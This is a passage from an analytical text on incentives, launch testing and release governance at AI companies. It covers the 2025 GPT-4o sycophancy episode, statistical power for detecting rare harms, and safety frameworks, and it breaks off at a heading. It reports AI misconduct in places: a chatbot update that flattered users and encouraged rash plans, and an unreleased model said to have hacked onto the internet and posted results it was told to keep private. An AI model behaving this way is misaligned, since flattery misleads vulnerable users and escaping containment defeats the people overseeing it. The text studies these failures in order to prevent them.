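Paying for both tasks gives the best result, but the company can do it only if it can measure safety work. A poor measure makes part of each person's pay depend on luck, which most people dislike. Holmstrom and Milgrom put the cost of this risk at rα²σ²/2, where r is how strongly staff dislike risk, α is the bonus per unit and σ² is the variance of the error in the measure. In the example, α is 1 and paying for both tasks beats flat pay by 0.5, so the advantage disappears once rσ² reaches 1.

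Few real employees would drop safety work completely for a small bonus. The general version of the model allows for this by letting the two tasks compete only partly for a worker's attention. Suppose the company can measure launch work exactly but can't measure safety work at all. Suppose also that a unit of safety work is always worth 3, and that each extra unit of launch work displaces d units of safety work. The best launch bonus is then 1 − 3d. If d is 0.1, the best bonus is 0.7. If d is 0.25, the best bonus is 0.25, and once d reaches a third, the company should pay no launch bonus. If launch work makes safety work easier, d is negative and a larger bonus is justified. Marlow's auditor can't measure d, but can ask staff what they put aside in the last two weeks before a launch.

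Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. Under their assumptions, each task should belong to only one worker, which supports naming a single owner for each risk. One worker should do the tasks that are easy to measure, and the other should do those that are hard to measure and have weaker bonuses. This supports having a separate safety team, since a launch bonus can't draw people away from safety work if they have no launch work to do. But they warn that an employer can't always separate output from quality. For example, an engineer who trains a model also decides how carefully to do it.

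### What the model leaves out

The paper describes its analysis of job design as a first pass. The analysis assumes that errors in measuring different tasks are unrelated, that all tasks compete equally for attention and that people keep the same tasks forever. The paper describes the underlying model as best suited to pay over a short period, from a month to perhaps a year. The model fits a promotion that depends on three years' work less well.

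The model also differs from an AI company in other ways. It assumes that the employer knows what safety work is worth and wants it done. If a company's leaders care too little about harm to outsiders, they can design pay that serves their own aims perfectly and still leaves the public exposed. The workers in the model have no preference between tasks, whereas real evaluators may care a great deal about the people who could be hurt, or fear the blame if something goes wrong. The model also covers only how one person divides the day, while Marlow's filter would use one team's budget to address another team's risk. Still, the model predicts that safety work will suffer where managers reward launches and can't see safety work, and an auditor can look for this.

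### What practitioners report

Most of the evidence about real companies comes from people who do what the industry calls responsible AI work, which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 of them at 19 organisations in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The interviewees most commonly said that their organisations measured them on work that brought in revenue. Those in product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or lost customers. Interviewees also described performance reviews that did not count responsible AI work, and 11 of the 26 volunteered to do it outside their official jobs.

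The volunteers resemble the staff in the model who give some effort without a bonus. But they also kept doing unrewarded work while their employers rewarded something else, which cannot happen in the simple example. Rewards seem to influence where people put their effort without fully determining it. The sample probably makes staff look more dedicated than they are, because the researchers looked for people already doing this work and found many through other interviewees. Anyone who had given it up for better-rewarded work was unlikely to be included.

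Most of the 26 also complained that no metric captured the real impact of their work, as we would expect from the model. But some thought a misleading metric was a bigger threat than having none, so adding a metric for safety work is not necessarily an improvement.

Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles, about half of them American. Asked what made it difficult to use generative AI responsibly, 37% of survey respondents chose a lack of incentives. More people chose a lack of training (39%), a lack of resources or tools (46%) and uncertainty about what responsible use looks like (77%). Incentives are evidently an obstacle, but a company that changed its rewards without explaining what responsible use looks like would leave the most common obstacle in place.

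The researchers also compared what respondents said about their workplaces with which of eight responsible practices the respondents had adopted. They reported the results as odds ratios, which show how many times higher the odds of something are in one group than in another. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Across the eight practices, the ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 for leadership commitment, from 1.83 to 7.06 for written principles, and from 2.20 to 14.44 for a policy on generative AI.

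These figures are odds ratios, which overstate how much more likely a practice is, yet the paper itself describes a practice as up to 14 times "more likely". The highest ratio, 14.44, is for adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, that ratio would mean about 43% of those with one did, roughly nine times as many. The relative difference is smaller for common practices. If 40% of people without a policy followed a practice, an odds ratio of 1.83 would mean 55% of those with one did.

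Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices. The exceptions were protecting private data and documenting how a system works, where the link was too weak to rule out chance. Smith and colleagues class both as tasks that take few resources and that one person can do alone. The strongest links were among resource-intensive group efforts such as audits. This fits the idea that goodwill is enough for small tasks but not for large ones. It also fits the simpler explanation that a product manager can't run an audit without a budget and permission, however good the incentives are.

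The survey can't separate these explanations, because it recorded everything at one time. A company that cares about safety may well have committed leaders, a policy, incentives and audits all at once, without any of them causing the others. Respondents also described both their workplace and their own conduct, and nobody checked either. A large technology company sent the interview invitation to its staff and partners, and some participants recommended others. Google funded the research. Many participants only used generative AI tools in their work, so the results may not apply to the companies that train the largest models.

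Earlier research portrayed product managers as deciding whether ethical concerns affect a product, because engineers and ethics specialists saw them that way. In the interviews, product managers mostly said that they upheld standards set by more senior managers, and some assumed that another team had already checked the product. If Marlow's auditor talks only to product managers, the audit may therefore miss the people who set the targets, whose choices matter most.

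Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies provides the broadest evidence. More than 120 of the studies report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and deadlines set by the people building the product, which left time for only superficial checks. Managers resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some staff chose other work because it had more resources, which is close to what the model predicts. Start-ups found it harder than large companies to support responsible AI work at all.

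By contrast, the reviewers found that some companies had made good documentation of how a model performs part of certain employees' performance targets, which kept them doing laborious work that people had previously done only on their own initiative. Other studies in the review raise the concern that documentation can turn into box-ticking. Both are consistent with the incentive model, since people do more of what the company measures, and the measure may not capture how well they do it.

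Having 120 studies adds less support than it might seem to, because they share many of the same weaknesses. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies in the review, and only two included a controlled experiment. The review includes the study by Rakova and colleagues, so that study isn't separate support. If people who do responsible AI work tend to feel undervalued, as people in many jobs do, interviewing more of them will produce the same complaint without showing how much safety work their companies neglected. Most of the research also concerned older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers single out OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that need more study.

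So many studies agree that it is reasonable to expect this problem in any given company. It is much less certain how large the problem is, or whether changing the rewards would fix it. To find out, a company would have to change the rewards for some randomly chosen teams, then compare how much safety work those teams and the others did.

### Checking the answers against the records

Marlow's auditor has also relied on interviews, but can compare them with what the teams did. Suppose the infrastructure team received 20 requests for safety work last year. Eight of them would also have saved money or made the service faster, and the team finished seven of those (88%) within a month. The other 12 would have brought the team no benefit, and it finished three of those (25%) within a month.

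The unrewarded requests may have been harder. To allow for that, the auditor looks only at jobs that the engineers had expected to take less than a week. Among these, the team finished all five rewarded jobs within a month, but only two of the six unrewarded ones. The numbers are too small to prove that rewards caused the difference, but the auditor can now ask about each of the four overdue jobs.

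## Weighing usage metrics against safety warnings before a launch

Marlow's auditor has time to notice a safety request that sits unfinished for months, but a launch decision can go wrong in a single meeting, when the usage results favour an update and the people who tested it have doubts. OpenAI made such a decision in April 2025 about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

Two detailed accounts describe what happened. OpenAI published its own a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clear the warning was.

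### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means trying to please users, including by complimenting them or encouraging their doubts, anger or rash plans.

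OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and so had no score to compare with their impression. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

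OpenAI's published rules for its models already said that the assistant should not flatter users, as Fortune pointed out. A test for flattery was also feasible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's engineers reportedly made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. When Turley began tracking usage in 2023, some colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

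HH also had to pass a check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite these concerns.

OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI also says staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so the Slack discussion may never have become a formal objection to HH. Former and current employees may remember the warning as clearer than it was, now that they know how the launch turned out. OpenAI was explaining a public failure and had a reason to describe the warning as vague. The messages themselves would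 show how clear it was. Either way, staff had noticed something, and the company had no rule for how much their impression should count against a good A/B test result.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. It started restoring an earlier version on Monday.

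In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said that the system prompt used at launch had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. If so, the problem came partly from training and partly from the system prompt, which staff could rewrite in an evening.

The March update that OpenAI restored, known to staff as GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which may be true if it meant more balanced than HH, the update it withdrew.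 A company that relies on rollbacks should therefore run each new safety test on both the new version and the one it would fall back to.

The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people went to hospital and three died. HH can't explain most of these cases, because users had it for only a few days and many of the conversations went on for weeks or months. Altman had begun receiving strange emails in March, before HH existed, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The cases show that the problem was wider than one bad update, though they can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

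### Why the A/B test favoured flattery

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes the training in more detail, and a post of the same title by the blogger ziyunli quotes more of the article. ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

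The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same things. Flattery would help a model that had learned it do well in such a test. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a supporting experiment in which Stanford researchers had more than 1,000 volunteers discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of them modified to be less agreeable. Volunteers who received flattering replies rated them more highly, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to ask it for advice again. They were also less willing to make up after an argument. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, but HH's results on daily return are consistent with them.

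A good A/B result was therefore poor evidence against the testers' doubts. Suppose, given those doubts, there is a 30% chance an update is mainly more flattering. If flattering updates win their A/B tests 80% of the time and real improvements win 60% of the time, a win raises that chance to 36%. These numbers are invented, but whenever flattering updates win more often than real improvements, a win should make the company slightly more worried about flattery.

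A/B tests also favour usage because usage is common and serious harm is rare. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share of users affected under the old version and p₂ the share under the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the versions don't differ, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time.

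If daily return rises from 50% to 51%, the term in square brackets is about 0.5 and the difference squared is 0.0001, so each group needs about 39,000 users. A rare harm requires much larger groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause these signs, but an update could make them more common. Detecting a 20% rise, to 0.084%, would require about 616,000 users in each group. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, so such a rise would affect 112,000 more people a week.

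In a test with 39,000 users per group, about 27 people would show these signs under the old version and 33 under the new one. The test would have roughly a one in ten chance of detecting a difference. Those counts are compatible with anything from a one-third fall in the harm to a rise of more than three-quarters. A launch report could truthfully state that the test "found no significant increase in harm", but this would be almost no evidence that harm had not increased.

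Someone also has to measure the harm, and the measurements contain errors. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 70 out of 100,000 users are affected, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags one unaffected user in 1,000. It would flag about 156 users, only 56 of them correctly. An experiment comparing groups of users would need about 2 million users per group.

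Flattery itself is much easier to measure. If the old version flatters in 10% of its replies to a set of test questions and the new one in 13%, about 1,800 replies from each version are enough to detect the difference, and no user has to see them.

| What the company compares | Old version | New version | Needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return daily | 50% | 51% | 39,000 users |
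| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.084% | 616,000 users |
| Users flagged by an imperfect detector | 0.156% | 0.167% | 2 million users |
| Flattering replies to test questions | 10% | 13% | 1,800 replies |

OpenAI had enough users to run the larger test. Two groups of 616,000 would have been about a quarter of one per cent of its roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The greater obstacle was the lack of data on distress among users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

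A company that measures harm may still give usage priority. In November 2020 the New York Times reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a system to predict which posts people would call bad and show them lower in the feed. In tests, users saw fewer of these posts but opened Facebook less often. Staff then tried demoting the posts less strongly. This left more of them in the feed but didn't reduce visits, and Facebook approved the change.

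The Wall Street Journal reported a similar case in September 2021. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not want to extend a change that limited heavily reshared posts if it materially reduced interactions between users. The weaker feed change was still better than doing nothing. But Facebook had in effect decided how many visits it was willing to lose and reduced harm only as far as that allowed, when it could have set a limit on harm and accepted the effect on visits.

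### Code Orange and "healthy engagement"

OpenAI faced the same choice again within months. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to agree with users' delusions. Some users found the new model cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", the middle level of a scale that runs from yellow to red. Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT’s lead narrows* explains that the scale shows how urgently a product needs improvement. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

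Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) also reports the 5% goal and that making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement. The column argues that OpenAI was increasingly settling internal arguments in favor of growth. Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor, but his column is not the only source for the 5% goal.

In December Altman raised the level to red and, according to Schechner and colleagues, asked staff for "better use of user signals". He thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on users' preferences. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the increase in daily users from this training as "a 'wow' bump".

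Staff could pursue the target of 5% more daily users without flattery. Altman's memo also asked for a faster and more reliable ChatGPT, and either improvement could bring people back. But staff had about two months to reach the target, and they already knew that training on user preferences had increased usage. If a limit on sycophancy had been written beside the growth goal, they would have known which ways of reaching it were unacceptable.

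OpenAI was extending its safety tests at the same time. In late October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. It also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. The company was evidently working on both growth and safety, so the growth target alone doesn't show that it had stopped caring about the harm.

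OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. Less time in the product can be a sign that it worked. OpenAI does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and users it really helps will want to keep subscribing.

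This is a reasonable argument for a company that sells subscriptions. A subscriber who gets an answer in two minutes pays as much as one who chats all evening, and costs less to serve. People also return to products that are useful without being manipulative, such as a good dictionary. However, a user who comes back because the last answer helped and a user who comes back after they have stopped talking to friends both count as returns. HH did better on daily return but was worse for users, so the measure failed in the case OpenAI was responding to.

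Advertising weakens the argument further, because a company that sells advertising can earn more from each extra visit. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* defends advertising by saying that clearly labelled, relevant options help people who are about to make a decision. It also presents record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of success.

### What changed in 2026

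OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models let people adjust their warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. OpenAI had tried to withdraw it in August 2025 but failed when users protested. One of them, Brandon Estrella, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. The daily return rate would count a user like him and a user the model had led into a delusion as equal successes, so it misses rare benefits as well as rare harms.

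The company also became more open about small changes. It had not announced the April 2025 update in advance and said too little about it in the release notes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January 2026 have a separate entry for a more conversational default personality in GPT-5.2 Instant. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Psychiatrists at Stanford had found that GPT-5 handled single exchanges well but failed to notice harmful patterns over many, a problem that short tests can miss.

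The largest change in testing is a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the model's reply and has the new version write another. Staff then count the faults in the new replies. Because the questions come from real users, the results should reflect real use better than results from deliberately difficult questions. The model is also less likely to identify the conversation as a test.

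*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method for predicting how often a model will misbehave once it is released. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried the method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any real usage data. The paper found that the method predicted changes in the rate of misbehaviour substantially better than the baselines, at least where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

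Such a test could have caught HH without exposing any users to it, if someone had thought to count flattering replies. But each simulated reply follows a conversation that the user had with a different model, so the method can't show how someone would change after weeks of flattery. It also has trouble detecting very rare faults. gmagazine's online summary of the paper puts the limit at one in 200,000 messages. That would be enough to detect Marlow's dangerous medical advice, which occurs once in 100,000 replies.

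Safety and popularity don't always conflict. Another 2026 change gave ChatGPT summaries that help it recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. But a company that checks every safety change this way must also decide what to do when users prefer the less safe version.

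OpenAI remains under commercial pressure. ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company now also faces legal pressure over safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable and engaging design can reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has yet established this. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

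OpenAI's most relevant promise, made in May 2025, was to block launches over behaviour problems even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. The new tests make it less likely that the company will have to rely on an impression alone, but they don't show what it does when testers have only an impression and the usage results are excellent.

### Deciding in advance how to decide

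Marlow's head of product earns more when updates launch, so the company needs to decide how to handle such a conflict before anyone sees the results. Its procedure has four parts, each with a drawback.

Before the test, the evaluation team writes down which harms it will measure, how it will measure them, and what result would stop the launch. The limit might be flattery in 12% of replies to a fixed set of questions. If staff choose the limit after seeing that their favourite version scored 13%, someone will find a reason to set it at 14%. The team also writes down what will happen if the test is too small to give a clear result. For a severe harm, an unclear result should lead to more testing, since "no significant increase" can mean that the test had too few users.

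Writing the first set of questions might take two weeks, and running them takes a day per update. False alarms increase with the number of limits. If Marlow sets ten, and each wrongly stops a harmless update 5% of the time, about 40% of harmless updates will fail at least one. At 0.5% per limit, about 5% will, but the tests then need more replies or users to detect a real problem. Marlow might set strict limits for three or four serious harms and only record the rest.

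A large user test can also harm users. If 616,000 users get a version that raises the rate of psychosis or mania by 20%, about 86 more people would show signs of it during the test. If Marlow has 2 million users a day, the test's two groups would include more than half of them. Marlow should therefore first test each version's replies on old conversations or written questions, and A/B test only the versions that pass.

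A named person should interpret any conflict between usage metrics and a safety warning. At Marlow, this is the owner of the relevant risk, or the deputy head of safety if the warning fits no listed risk. Whoever interprets the conflict needs access to the A/B results and the testers' notes, and should not receive a bonus tied to usage. Whether that person can also stop the launch is a separate decision.

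The interpreter writes half a page on what the company would expect to see if the warning were right. With HH, that would have included higher ratings and more daily visits, so the company could not have used those results to overrule the testers. Fewer factual errors would not have disproved the warning either, because a model can be accurate and still flatter users. This exercise takes about a day, and the interpreter will sometimes mistake a harmless change of tone for a dangerous one.

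A written warning should be able to stop a launch. "It feels off" is hard to act on, so Marlow asks the tester for three example conversations, a sentence on who might suffer, and a suggested way to check. If a second tester tries the update independently and agrees, the launch waits for up to three working days while the evaluators build a quick test. The interpreter must then either clear the update or state in writing what is still wrong.

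Suppose Marlow releases 12 updates a year and testers object to four of them, once correctly. The procedure then takes 12 working days, nine of them for false alarms. If the correct warning concerned the faulty medical advice, it would prevent about 100 dangerous replies a day, or 3,000 if nobody else noticed the fault for a month. Many companies would accept that trade-off, although any that release urgent security fixes would need an exception for them.

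Marlow should record how each warning turned out, but not judge its testers too soon. If one warning in four is correct on average, there is a 10% chance that eight in a row will be false alarms. Testers who expect a reprimand after three false alarms will stop writing down their warnings.

Following heavy users for weeks can reveal slow-developing problems that a test of a few days would miss. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more, but it suggests that heavy users are the group to watch.

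If the heaviest 5% of Marlow's users account for half of the cases of psychosis or mania, the rate among them is 0.7%. Detecting a 20% rise then takes about 61,000 heavy users per group instead of 616,000 ordinary users. Marlow has only 100,000 heavy users, so with 50,000 in each group, the smallest rise it could reliably detect is about 22%. It must select them by their usage before the test, because the update itself may change who becomes a heavy user. Using smaller groups of heavy users doesn't reduce the expected harm, since a 20% rise would still cause about 86 extra cases.

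Following these users for four weeks before launch would delay every update by a month. Marlow can reserve this for changes to personality, memory or the use of feedback. For other updates, it can launch on time and keep a random group of users on the old version for three months as a comparison. Everyone else then bears the risk while Marlow collects the evidence, and the infrastructure team has to run two versions. Staff will also want to look at the results early. If they check ten times and react to the first significant difference, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. The plan should therefore fix the dates of the checks and require stronger evidence at the early ones.

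## Deciding who can delay or stop a release

If Marlow's interpreter still thinks an update is dangerous when the three days are up, the head of product currently decides whether to launch it, despite the launch bonus. Marlow could keep this arrangement and treat the interpreter's half page as advice, or let the interpreter block the launch. It also has to decide which changes need approval and how long the evaluators get to test them.

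### Advice or a veto

An advisory gate keeps one person responsible for the whole result, including the cost of waiting, but that person may count only the company's costs. Suppose a month's delay costs Marlow $1 million in sales, while launching a faulty update costs it $2 million in refunds and lost customers and does another $8 million of harm to users. Someone who counts only Marlow's money should delay the update if the chance of a fault is above 50%. Someone who also counts the harm to users should delay it if the chance is above 10%. If Marlow's written warnings are right one time in four, a head of product who counts only the company's money would overrule every one of them, even though the harm to users would justify a delay.

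A veto can also block an update that should be released. If the company blames its safety manager for accidents but never for delays, the manager has a reason to refuse an update with a 1% chance of a fault, even though the expected harm is $100,000 and the delay costs $1 million.

Marlow settles on letting the interpreter veto a launch, with only the chief executive able to overrule the veto. To do so, the chief executive must give written reasons before the launch and send a copy to a board member. This takes an hour. It obliges the chief executive to name the benefit that justifies the risk, and it lets someone check a year later whether the benefit arrived. If the chief executive doesn't reply, the launch waits, whereas under an advisory gate it would usually go ahead.

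The chief executive also wants the launch, so this arrangement only moves the conflict up one level. But a chief executive is responsible for lawsuits and the company's reputation as well as this quarter's usage, and has to make the decision openly.

### Which changes count, and how long testers get

A veto over launches does little good if a dangerous change doesn't count as a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which deals with the most serious risks, covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Examples are new frontier models, major new features, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, decides whether unclear cases are covered.

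The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The flattering GPT-4o update would hardly have qualified, and neither would Marlow's medical advice. A company therefore needs another gate for less severe harms, with a wider definition of a launch. Marlow's definition covers new model weights, system prompt edits, filter changes, new tools for the model and new user groups.

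That comes to about 300 changes a year, of which 12 are model updates. Testing every change for six days would take 1,800 days, so Marlow fully tests only the 12 updates and gives the other 288 changes a one-hour check, which takes 36 working days in total. Teams may be tempted to split a large change into small ones to avoid the full tests, so once a quarter the evaluators run those tests on the live service with all the small changes combined.

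Testing time needs protection too, because a late model can leave Marlow's evaluators with only three of their six days. About one health reply in 2,000 contains dangerous medical advice, so reviewers who read 500 a day have a 78% chance of seeing at least one such reply in six days, 53% in three days and 22% in one. Under Marlow's rule, the six days start when the evaluators receive the final version, so a late model delays the launch. Any later change to the weights restarts the six days, because the research team might otherwise hand over an unfinished version to start them early.

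Companies also have to decide whether staff may use a model before it passes review. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased model that OpenAI withdrew in July 2026. Among other things, it had hacked its way onto the internet and publicly posted test results it had been told to keep private. Staff also use internal models to write the code for later ones, so a fault can spread to those models before any customer sees it.

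OpenAI's written rules covered some internal use of its models. The Preparedness Framework applies to an important agent that only employees use if the agent substantially advances what such systems can do. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers internal use in only "some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. OpenAI went further after the break-in at Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

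The drawback of an internal gate is that it keeps the best tool from the company's own staff, including those who study its dangers. OpenAI dealt with this in August by moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments before other research. Marlow doesn't train models that could attack anyone, so it needs a gate only for agents that can reach the internet or change its code.

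### Who decides at the large companies

For the most serious risks at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend launching, ask for more tests or propose stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time and chooses its chair, who has final say within the group.

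OpenAI's internal safety review is advisory, but the board and its Safety and Security Committee have authority above it. *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (Peters, 2024) reported that the committee would gain the power to delay launches over safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

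That veto is useful only if the committee learns of a disagreement in time. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require anyone to tell it whenever leadership rejects the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so someone who raised a warning can find out what happened to it. According to the November post, decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so an outsider can't tell which ones the group reviews.

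Anthropic comes closer to having an internal veto, because its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions. Under the 2024 version of its policy, the officer and the chief executive made these decisions together and shared them with the board before going ahead. How much power the officer has to stop a release depends on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree, and on who can replace the officer.

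Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum makes the decision on a new model. Microsoft's 2025 framework gave the final decision to the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, who received the test results with a written recommendation. Under Meta's 2025 framework, senior decision-makers reviewed a model's risk and determined its rating. Until the company reduced the risk, a "high" rating barred release and a "critical" rating stopped development.

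In most of these chains, a senior manager who also answers for the company's commercial results makes the final decision. That is normal in business, and someone has to weigh the benefits. But it leaves the written record and the board as the safeguards against a bad decision, so a reader of such a framework should check what the board learns before a launch.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

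If a company delays a launch, a rival may release something similar with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

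Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. OpenAI's wording is narrower, allowing it to weaken safeguards but not remove them. Experts in Fortune's report were divided on the new framework, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it.

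The rule is based on the idea that a safeguard prevents less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If attackers can already get everything they need from a rival's model, OpenAI's strictness mostly inconveniences honest customers. The rule's weakness is the word "meaningfully". Suppose a careless rival has created 100 units of risk, and weaker safeguards at one other company would add 5. That company may decide that 5 is not a meaningful increase, but if six companies reason the same way, they add 30.

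The rule requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer. Two companies that both follow it can't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to be stricter than the other. But both could still lower their protections to just above those of the most careless company in the field.

It is also hard to see how OpenAI could use the rule honestly. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it has had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company without that knowledge can't rigorously confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker. Altman and Brockman have proposed shared standards, partly so that more careful companies don't fall behind.

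Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused and others did not, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That argument is sound if a pause hands the lead to a careless developer, but weaker if rivals would also pause, as events later that year suggest they sometimes do.

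### Launches that went round the gate

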